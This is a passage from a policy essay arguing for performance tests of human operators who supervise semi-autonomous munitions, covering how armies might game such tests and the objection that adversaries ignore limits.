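A government could require a performance test instead of choosing a number in advance. An army would state how many munitions each operator will supervise, how often approval requests will arrive and where the munitions will fly. Operators would then have to keep wrongful approvals and missed targets below set limits under those conditions. An army with better cameras or training could qualify for more munitions per operator.

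The Pentagon could make this change by adding a few words to its directive. The directive already requires realistic testing of semi-autonomous weapons, so it would only need to add a requirement to test operators at the highest workload the service plans to give them, and to publish or at least record the result. Because commanders must already use weapons as tested, this would limit the ratio.

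An army could cheat by using easy scenes, choosing its best operators or repeating the test until it passed. In the earlier test, operators pass only if they make no mistakes in 300 judgements about protected people. A crew with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the army runs the test 14 times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about half. The tester therefore has to report every attempt, and should keep the scenes secret from the unit until the test.

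The American testing office could do this work, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Testing would also have to continue after the weapon entered service. For autonomous weapons that need certification, Kelly's bill would require new tests after any significant change to the software or to where the weapon is used. Retesting operators makes sense too, since a crew that passed over open fields may do much worse over a town.

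Allies could observe each other's tests, or agree to accept results from a common set of scenes. Enemies couldn't verify each other's secret tests. But a national test would be useful even without a treaty, because the army would learn how often its own operators were likely to kill the wrong person.

### The enemy who ignores the rules

Military planners object that fixed limits help an enemy who ignores them. The White House memorandum says America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy must consider what adversaries are doing, and that a new rule may be outdated in six months.

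The objection is strongest against a fixed number of vehicles. An army with 100 operators and a limit of four munitions each can fly 400, while an enemy with as many operators can fly 2,000 by assigning 20 to each. Part of this advantage doesn't depend on careless attacks. In the earlier queue, four munitions send 24 requests an hour and the operator has time for 42, so the limit leaves time for careful review unused. Beyond ten munitions, though, the operator can't keep up, and any further advantage comes from shorter checks or from attacks that nobody checks.

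A limit on approvals would do the most harm during a mass attack, when an army has the best reason to act fast. The House bill partly addresses this by exempting missile defence, and Kelly's bill does so by not prohibiting autonomous systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. These exemptions weaken target discrimination relatively little because the targets are mostly missiles and drones. Extending them to attacks on people would be much harder to justify.

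The objection is weaker against a performance test, because the rule doesn't become obsolete when the technology improves. An army that develops a better interface can retake the test and raise its ratio. But testing takes time, which could matter to a country like Ukraine that is changing its drones during a war. A short test with recorded combat video might be enough for a small software update, with a full test only for a higher ratio or a different kind of target.

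An enemy's violations also don't release an army from its own duties towards civilians. Looser rules can help the enemy, as Gallego's letter argues. If an enemy can trick overloaded operators into bombing a village in an allied country, the United States may lose the base it launched the munitions from.
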